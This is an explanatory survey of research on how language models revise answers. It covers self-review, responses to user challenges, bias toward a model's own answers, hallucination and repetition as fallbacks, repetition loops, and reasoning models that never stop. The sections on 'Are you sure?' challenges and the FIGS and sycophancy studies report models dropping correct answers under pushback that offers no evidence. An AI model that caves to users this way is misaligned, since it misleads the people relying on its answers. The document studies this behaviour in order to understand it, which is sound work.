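A challenge can be a useful hint in ordinary conversation, because people presumably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and users challenge 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they challenge 7 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so a challenged answer has a 44% chance of being right. Some doubt is then reasonable, although "Are you sure?" doesn't indicate which other answer to give. Most experiments on this behaviour challenge right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge in them gives no evidence that the answer is wrong.

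### When a second answer beats the first

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A review then changes 20% of the right answers to wrong ones and 30% of the wrong answers to right ones. The model loses 14 right answers and gains 9, so 65 are right afterwards. The total falls, even though the review corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones, because the model started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

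If a is the first accuracy, s the share of right answers spoiled and r the share of wrong answers repaired, the accuracy after the review is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The review helps only if the ratio of the repair rate to the spoiling rate, r/s, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before the review. At 70% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 2.3 times the spoiling rate, and at 90% it must be more than nine times. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% accuracy and then spoils 20% of its right answers, it loses 18 of them and has only 10 wrong answers to repair.

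A review has to tell wrong answers from right ones, which requires something the first attempt lacked, such as new evidence or a way to test the answer. Without either, the model is choosing again from the same probabilities. For the Harrowmere Bridge, switching from "March" (66.5%) to "June" (24.5%) gives the correct month, but by the model's own estimate it makes a right answer much less likely. If the model had first sampled "October" (9%), however, switching to "March" would make a right answer more likely by the same estimate.

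*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies a similar standard to claims made by users. An update is warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, whether or not the new answer is correct. A model that changes its answer from March to June because a user says "June" without giving a reason has made an unwarranted update, even though June is correct.

### Asking a model to check its work

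In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. The request to review was the only prompt for a revision. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA), and factual questions that require combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA). The table gives accuracy in percent.

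| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, facts | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

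In the last column, the researchers used the known right answers to stop the process as soon as the model was correct. Earlier studies had reported impressive gains from self-correction under this rule. But the rule sets the spoiling rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. The model also learns which of its answers are wrong, which is a large hint in a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two random guesses among the other four would fix half of the wrong answers and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The model reached 89.7%, so elimination alone could explain nearly all of the gain.

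When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers once without the answer key, its score on common-sense questions fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4-Turbo's score on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 88% after one review with one prompt, but only to 91% with another. None of the prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2 improved on the accuracy of the first answers.

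All of these models date from 2023. The factual test is the weakest part of the study because it had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's fall from 49% to 43% is a difference of six correct answers.

### "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a user's challenge in the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, on topics including science and logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer without offering any evidence. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The researchers used greedy decoding, so the changes came from the challenge rather than random sampling.

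| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| User claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

Plain disagreement did as much damage as an appeal to a teacher, and slightly more than a claimed doctorate.

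Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes did follow correctness to some extent. They did not follow it closely enough. GPT-4 changed about 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Since it began with an accuracy of 88%, it lost about 9 right answers in 100 and could gain at most 4. (These rates are averages over several tasks, so the sum is only approximate. The measured loss was 6.4 points.)

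*Not One Belief* (2026) attributes most of the effect on short factual answers to the rival answer that a user names, and very little to the disagreement itself. Users in the FlipFlop experiments named no rival, but the classification tasks had a fixed set of labels, so the model always had an alternative to choose from. This may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. A user who doubts that a bridge opened in March may have less influence if they don't suggest another month.

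Counting changed answers can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes abandoning a right answer after pushback that contains no new information from correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. *FIGS* (2026) ran 55 conversations with GPT-5.6-Luna in which the user produced valid new evidence partway through. A measure that counts changes of position flagged 25 of the conversations, but in 14 of those the model had responded correctly to the evidence. Training a model to lower this count could teach it to ignore good evidence as well as challenges that offer none.

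### Too much confidence, then too little

The FlipFlop models readily changed their answers when challenged, but chatbots are also known for defending wrong answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that could detect both tendencies. The researchers gave a model two possible latitudes for an obscure city and recorded the probability it assigned to each. They then told it that another model had chosen the same latitude, the other latitude, or an answer they did not reveal. This second model was fictitious, and the researchers gave it a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. In half of the trials the first model could see its own earlier answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

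This design allows a comparison with an ideal reasoner. If the model gives its answer a probability p, and an adviser with accuracy q chooses the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

For p = 80% and q = 70%, the result is 63%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. When Google's Gemma 3 12B could not see its answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes. In this example, a change that large would lower the probability to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice changed its confidence only 1.10 times as much as the rule prescribes.

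An ideal reasoner switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time on a question with two options, which is no better than a coin toss. Its advice still usually overturned answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence.

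Opposing advice changed 39% of Gemma's answers when it could see its earlier answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. When the second model's choice was not revealed, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was on average 21 points too high. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma favours an answer because it is its own. They ruled out simple copying with a test on odd and even numbers, in which Gemma usually replaced a wrong answer that they had presented as its own.

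An ordinary chat resembles the trials with a visible answer and opposing advice, where the two biases largely offset each other. Gemma's final confidence in those trials was only about 9 points too high on average. The model can still be unreliable on individual questions, keeping a wrong answer it is confident in and giving up a right one it is less sure of.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same preference for a visible answer, though the researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence. A small DeepSeek model ignored the advice. The researchers argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain the pattern, since a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. The argument is reasonable, but the advice was presented as coming from a model with a stated accuracy, and a user who says "that's wrong" may have a different effect.

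### Errors that a model leaves in its own reply

If a model favours its own answers, it should also overlook its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the user would ask about 1 + 1 and then claim that the answer is 3, or Tsui would insert that claim into the model's reply and let the model continue. The models often corrected the user but did not correct the same error in their own reply.

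The errors ranged from trivial ones like this to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error) / (accuracy after user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's but in only 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could often correct the error when it was in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

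*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases after an error of its own. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

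Tsui explains both results by the training data. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that introduce a correction, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contains 30 and 170 of them. A model trained on the first kind of text rarely writes "Wait" after its own mistake. Once the word is there, a re-examination is the likely continuation. In support of this, Tsui trained a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. (A later section discusses training for self-correction.)

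These figures are for inserted errors, which the models might never have made on their own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

The other limit is more important for anyone who wants to add "Wait" to every reply. In this experiment, the word always followed an error, so the results measure how often it repairs a wrong answer (r in the formula above) but not how often it would spoil a right one (s).

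### Reasoning past the right answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, on 60 competition mathematics problems. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to keep it working, whether or not it was right. They cut it off at limits between 500 and 16,000 tokens, which let them record the answer it would have given at each limit.

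With extra reasoning, the R1 model sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, after reasoning that it might have overcounted, it had changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which this model moved from right to wrong. In 54 of them (67.5%), it explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, the text had deteriorated.

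The study reports that changes from right to wrong begin to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 7,000 tokens. This figure is doubtful, because the study's counts don't match its reported accuracy. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, it counts 43 answers corrected and 61 made wrong, a net loss of 18. On 60 problems, that should have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The fall from the peak of 55.8% at 12,000 tokens is also only about half a problem. The decline was clearer on 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

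The evidence that long reasoning lowers overall accuracy is therefore modest, but the 54 cases are good evidence that models talk themselves out of right answers. Adding "Wait" might have caused the problem, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at 312 solutions that ran past 8,000 tokens without it. Accuracy fell with length there too, but harder problems lead to longer solutions, so that comparison can't settle whether "Wait" was the cause. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easier problems, compared with 8,000 on the hardest. The formula would predict this, since a model that is already right on most problems has more right answers to withdraw.

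Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, cite this work and call the pattern "answer drift": a correct answer appears somewhere in the reasoning, but the final answer is wrong. They analysed 960 solutions by a small reasoning model. Accuracy fell sharply as the solutions got longer, but wrong solutions also tended to recalculate the same numbers more often than right ones of similar length. In the shortest group, the rate was about three times as high. Recalculation is therefore a warning sign in addition to length, although it may be a symptom of a difficult problem and not the cause of the error. (Later sections cover their remedy, and reasoning that never ends.)

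### What a model can check and what it can only recall

The same experiments also provide strong evidence that self-correction helps. The R1 model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, a gain much larger than the later decline. Part of the gain must come from having enough tokens to finish the calculation, but the model also found and fixed many errors along the way, and these should be weighed against the 54 answers it abandoned.

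Revision helps in mathematics because a model can reach the same result by a different route. If it has calculated 17 × 23 as 381, it can split the multiplication into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which gives 391. The two results disagree, so the model can look for the mistake. Running a program is an even better check, because it produces an error message or a failed test that the model didn't have when it wrote the code. Lee and colleagues also name mathematics and code with tests as areas where intermediate answers can be verified.

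A model has no such second way to check the opening month of an obscure bridge. When it reviews the answer "March", it uses the same weights that produced that answer. Occasionally it may recall a related fact, such as an opening ceremony on midsummer's day, which would be evidence for June. But a model that has barely learned about the bridge is unlikely to have learned that fact either.

Guessing again also helps less when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 opening months right, and a review changes 20% of its answers at random. The model loses 6 right answers. It also changes 14 wrong ones, but only one of the eleven other months is correct in each case, so it gains about one right answer. For facts like these, a review is more useful if the model can answer "I don't know". Abstaining when two answers disagree, as in the check by Kalai and colleagues, never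 replaces a right answer with a new error.

The seahorse emoji question involves both situations. The model can check each emoji it produces, and it is right to retract a tropical fish. But its opening "Yes" depends on recall, and comparing a fish with a seahorse doesn't test whether a seahorse emoji exists.

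## From invented facts to repeated text

When a model has no correct answer left to give, it can invent an answer or copy something already in its reply. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) proposed in *From Loops to Oops* that hallucination and repetition are both "fallback behaviours" under epistemic uncertainty, and studied which one a model uses. The models they tested came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the rates below are historical figures.

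Degenerate text repeats itself word for word or restates the same content with small variations. Ivgi and colleagues treat word-for-word repetition as a separate stage, so in their ordering "degenerate text" mainly means restatements.

### Lists that ask for too much

The main test has 95 questions with short lists of correct answers. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." for the model to continue. The rings have five colours, so a model that fills all 25 places must hallucinate or repeat itself.

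The researchers added 100 list questions from an existing collection, then replaced their subjects with invented ones. For example, they asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. They also had models write biographies of 125 people, from very obscure to very well known.

The models generated the lists with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not affect the results. Most of the detailed comparisons use Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes trained on the same text. The other models are OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, including versions tuned to follow instructions.

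Each answer counts as correct or hallucinated the first time it appears and as a repetition every time after that. In one list of the solar system's planets, the model names all eight and then adds Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It fills the remaining twelve places by repeating the last four names. The score is 8 correct answers, 5 hallucinations and 12 repetitions.

### Stronger models invent more and repeat less

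Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, hallucinated more, and repeated themselves less. On the questions about invented subjects, where every answer is wrong, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in models with under one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

Longer training had the same effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself early in training, and later produced more correct answers and more hallucinations. Instruction tuning generally had this effect too, but Llama 3 70B was an exception. It gave fewer answers of every kind and often stopped early or changed the subject.

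The request for 25 answers does not fully explain this trend, which remained when the researchers removed the number from the prompt. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Biographies of obscure people showed a similar shift, although their prompts set no target length.

This makes the failures of stronger models harder to notice. Anyone can see that a list names Vesta four times, but a reader has to look up an invented manga title to know that it is false.

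Newer evidence supports this. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that used things that do not exist. Confident fabrication was the most common kind of hallucination in every model. Two reasoning models from MiniMax also failed by using up their whole output budget on reasoning without giving an answer.

### The order within one reply

The planets reply also shows the usual order within a single output. Pythia 12B almost always began with correct answers, then hallucinated, and finally repeated itself. For every combination of model and dataset the researchers tested, this order was very unlikely to be random (p < 10⁻⁸).

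An answer can't count as a repetition until it has appeared once, so the labels partly determine the order. But they don't require hallucinations to come before repetitions. After Neptune, for example, the model could have gone back to Mercury instead of adding Pluto.

The change is gradual in longer texts. Ivgi and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length, so a text of 100 tokens with 70 different ones scores 0.7. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score between 0.7 and 0.8. The models' biographies fell below this range much sooner, and those by weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B first restated which shows she had appeared in, then began to repeat whole passages word for word.

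Ivgi and colleagues attribute this progression to growing uncertainty. However, a model also has more text to copy as its reply gets longer. Uncertainty and text length increase together in these experiments, so the order alone can't show which one causes the repetition.

### Sampling and permission to stop

If greedy decoding causes the repetition, sampling should reduce it. Raising the temperature made Pythia 12B repeat itself less, but the model also hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because random sampling skipped some correct answers that greedy decoding would have picked.

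The researchers also tried to teach the models when to stop. Before each question, they showed the base models three finished lists, each followed by a change of topic. This barely changed how Pythia and OLMo answered. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 changed the topic much more often, though the hallucinated share of their answers still grew with model size. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to include only facts they were sure of, nearly all hallucinated more.

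The paper concludes that these fallbacks are unavoidable in current pretrained models. That seems too strong even for the models of the time, because the Llama models often stopped once they had seen how to stop. Later assistants can decline to answer far more often, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions.

### Why each copy makes the next more likely

Running out of answers might explain why a model first repeats a name in a list, but not why it then repeats the same names until the end. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how repetition sustains itself by repeating a sentence such as "I love oranges" up to 100 times and recording the probability the model assigned to each token in each copy. The model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles.

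When a sentence had already appeared once, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was strongest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which include most sentences that greedy decoding produces. It also occurred with strings of random words, so the effect doesn't depend on a missing fact.

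The following illustration uses invented probabilities. Suppose a model has written "It opened in March." once and may write the same sentence again.

| Copies so far | Probability of another copy | Share of sampled replies that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 4% |
| 4 | 90% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 99% | 2.4% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the probabilities in the rows above it. Most replies escape early, and only about 1 in 40 reaches six copies. If the probability of another copy had stayed at 10%, only 1 in 100,000 would have. A reply with six copies is unlikely to escape. If the probability of another copy stayed at 99% from then on, about 60% of these replies would add at least 50 more.

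Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer models and up to 200 copies. They found that top-p sampling, a common method, can remove the remaining chance of escape. It keeps tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, and discards the rest. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 95%, it passes the threshold alone and all other tokens are discarded.

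With a threshold of 90%, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages had become inescapable by the last ten copies, compared with none without the threshold. Lowering the temperature before applying the threshold makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 82.3% is enough to guarantee that the token is chosen.

### What copies the text inside a model

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, a type of attention head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence ABCAB, which a model should continue with C. An earlier attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

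In the bridge example, this mechanism would find the earlier "opened in" and favour "March" again. More copies give it more places to find the same answer. In ordinary text, induction heads help a model reuse an unfamiliar name or follow a pattern from a few examples. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads damages that ability. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output scores so much that the other heads have little effect.

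Feed-forward networks also contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models. They compared each feed-forward neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity over the 30 tokens after. A few neurons became much more active, and the strongest ones grew more active as the repetition went on. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller concentration in the middle layers.

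Switching the repetition neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops remained. Switching them on produced loops in texts that had none. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general. Switching on randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of this effect probably comes from disturbing the model.

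How these neurons relate to induction heads is unclear. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* cites an analysis in which the neurons often amplify the heads' copying signal. Hiraoka and Inui found that the neurons and heads shared some layers in Gemma 2B, but that their layers matched poorly in Pythia and Llama. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating internal features linked to repetition also produced repetitive text. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 small, an old model, and weaker in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

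These findings are relevant to the seahorse loops, even though those replies rarely repeat a sentence exactly. Repeated attempts like "The seahorse emoji is…, no wait" use the same wording and change only the animal. The same copying mechanism could make that wording more probable with each attempt while leaving the choice of animal open. This would explain how accumulated corrections help sustain a loop after a wrong emoji starts it, but it is an inference, because none of these experiments measured correction loops.

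### Training a model to find repetition less likely

Xu and colleagues used their measurements to design a training method called DITTO. They took sentences from the training text, repeated each one until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. In simplified notation, the loss for a token in copy n is

L = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ · pₙ₋₁|)

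where pₙ is the token's probability in copy n and pₙ₋₁ its probability in the previous copy. The loss is lowest when pₙ equals λ times pₙ₋₁. With λ = 0.5, a token that has a probability of 80% in one copy should fall to 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. Half of the training steps used ordinary text, so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where it should.

The table compares the results under greedy decoding. Unlikelihood training, an earlier method, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

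| Text | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Unlikelihood training, strictest version | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% |
| Human writers | 1.1% | 0.01% |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but Xu and colleagues report that its text often had little to do with the prompt. DITTO slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text, and human judges preferred its output to the ordinary model's in 84% of comparisons. Of the methods they tested, only DITTO reversed the self-reinforcement effect. DITTO's advantage is much smaller with top-p sampling, where the ordinary model already repeated only 0.08% of its sentences.

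DITTO doesn't teach a model new facts, so a model trained with it may invent planets when it runs out of planets to list, as Pythia did at higher temperatures. Xu and colleagues tested fluency and summaries rather than factual lists, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### How often newer models repeat themselves

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, provide the broadest recent count of degenerate texts. They generated 256,000 texts with 16 open models from openings that named no topic, such as "Actually,". They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

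By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of the degenerate texts kept repeating until they reached the 4,096-token limit, so nearly all of them were also cases of non-termination.

These figures provide little evidence about missing knowledge, because the prompts asked for no facts. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. With the template, the models tended to ask what the user wanted and then stop. Over a quarter of the degenerate texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "thank". Many of these look like replies that continued after they were complete.

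How often a model loops also depends on the task. Chen and Wang found loops in 0% of Qwen3-4B's replies to prompts for prose and 21% of its replies to prompts for structured output, such as data records. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Structured text repeats the same labels and punctuation by design, so a model starts with a pattern to copy.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) comes closer to the question of missing facts. It counted how many hallucinated answers to factual questions kept repeating a false statement. Across three reasoning models and two sets of questions, the share ranged from 5.6% to 17.9%. This shows that hallucination and repetition occur together, but a comparison with correct answers would be necessary to show that one makes the other more likely. (The next section covers long reasoning, where *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning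 Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping has returned after becoming less common in ordinary chat models.)

### Does uncertainty cause the repetition?

Ivgi and colleagues created situations in which a model had no correct answer to give, and it repeated itself. This is evidence that such situations can lead to repetition, but not that a gap in knowledge is necessary. A model prompted to list 25 planets may have learned all eight, but the prompt requires more than exist, in a format that makes another numbered line the natural continuation. The biographies of obscure people test missing knowledge more directly.

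In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) show that small models loop easily even when they aren't asked a difficult question. They gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases, and the larger Pythia 6.9B did so in 83%, although it should know more.

They then compared these natural loops with copied ones, where the prompt already contained the repeated passage twice. The output was the same in both cases, but in the natural loops the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. In the copied loops, the probability started low and rose sharply after the second copy. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because the researchers had selected the natural prompts for producing a loop.

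High confidence in the repeated tokens seems to count against uncertainty as the cause. Ivgi and colleagues answer that a model may be uncertain internally, fall back on repetition, and then give the repeated tokens high scores. That is possible, but then token probabilities can't confirm or refute their explanation. A test would need another measure of the model's uncertainty, such as a probe on the question before the reply begins.

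Mahaut and Franzon's results for attention heads suggest that more than one process causes loops. Two heads contributed to both kinds of loop, while others were active in only one. In the natural loops, the two shared heads reached full strength only at the second repetition, when the text contained enough copies to imitate. The process that starts a natural loop may therefore differ from the one that sustains it.

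Other cases show that knowledge is only part of the explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B looped in 13% of conversations when run with one program and in under 1% with another. The weights were identical, so the model had learned the same facts. Loops also occur in models that transcribe scanned pages, where the answer is on the page, although a blurred scan could still make a model unsure of the text. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cut these loops by up to 87.6% by training the models to prefer a good transcription to a looping one.

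The training text is another possible cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetition in the training text led to more in the output. Since they changed the training text themselves, this is good evidence that its repetition was a cause.

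Vera Zúñiga's comparison shows that training data can't be the whole explanation. He started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, giving the model only the last two tokens as context. Pythia 160M ended up repeating a single token from 43% of its starts, while GPT-Neo 125M, which was trained on the same collection of text, did so from 5%. The difference held across larger models in both families. It may not carry over to ordinary prompts, because the results changed when the models had nine more tokens of context. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about findings that rest mainly on Pythia.

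The evidence is much stronger for what sustains a loop than for what starts one. Researchers have shown that adding copies of a text raises the probability of another copy, even when the text is random words. Uncertainty about a fact is a plausible trigger, but so are greedy decoding, a repetitive format and a reply that fails to end. To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, researchers could invent a set of bridges and teach a model the opening month of each bridge in one half of the set. They could then ask about all the bridges in the same words and count the loops in each half.

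## Reasoning models that do not stop

Reasoning models learn to revisit their earlier work from training text in which many steps restate the problem, question a result or start again. These steps are useful only if they lead to something new. When they don't, the chain of thought may continue until it reaches the output limit, and the user may never see an answer.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check both the working and the answer. (A later section on changes to generation covers doom looping on factual prompts.)

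### Loops in competition mathematics

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested nine open reasoning models on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The researchers used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 replies to each problem at six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a reply as looping if some run of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. The table gives the results for greedy decoding.

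| Model | Replies that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 models are "students" trained on reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, but the smaller student looped more than seven times as often. The researchers therefore blame errors in what the students learned.

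Hard problems led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its replies to the hardest problems and 13% of its replies to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, apparently for an unrelated reason. They often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems. Uncertainty can't explain this kind of loop, because the model had finished its work and only had to end the reply.

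In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) looked only at failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems by three models from the R1-Distill-Qwen family. They counted the attempts in which the model kept resuming from a step it had already found to be wrong.

| Model size | Greedy decoding | Top-p (nucleus) sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
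| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they are not directly comparable with the first table. If a model fails in half of its attempts and loops in 48% of those failures, looping failures make up 24% of all attempts. The figures also don't show that looping caused the failures, since a model may loop on a problem it would have failed anyway.

### The easy step and the hard one

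In one of the published loops, OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem in which the letters A to L are paired at random into six two-letter words, with the letters in each word in alphabetical order. It had to find the chance that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating the rule about alphabetical order until its sentences were almost identical.

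The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and let the student and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found useful insights in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

Their explanation concerns choices that a model can't tell apart. Suppose that at some point in the teacher's text, the correct next step follows with probability 1 − p and a restatement of something already known follows with probability p. The student can't distinguish the correct step from others that would suit similar problems, so it has n candidates. Training leads it to divide the probability among them, and each gets

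(1 − p)/n

The restatement is easy to learn and keeps its full probability p, so greedy decoding will choose it whenever the number of candidates n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 30%, three candidates are enough, because they split the remaining 70% equally and each gets only 23.3%.

The researchers tested this idea by training a small transformer on an artificial task. (The figures here come from the paper's corrected version.) Each problem is a map in which a start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives the map as a list of connections. In the training examples, each move has a 70% chance of going towards the goal and a 30% chance of going back to the start.

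The only difficult choice is at the junction, and the model did not learn to make it. Each path there should therefore get about 14% of the probability, less than half as much as going back. As expected, the model moved back and forth between the start and the junction under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, although choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%. When the paths were shorter, the model learned which one to take and the loops disappeared.

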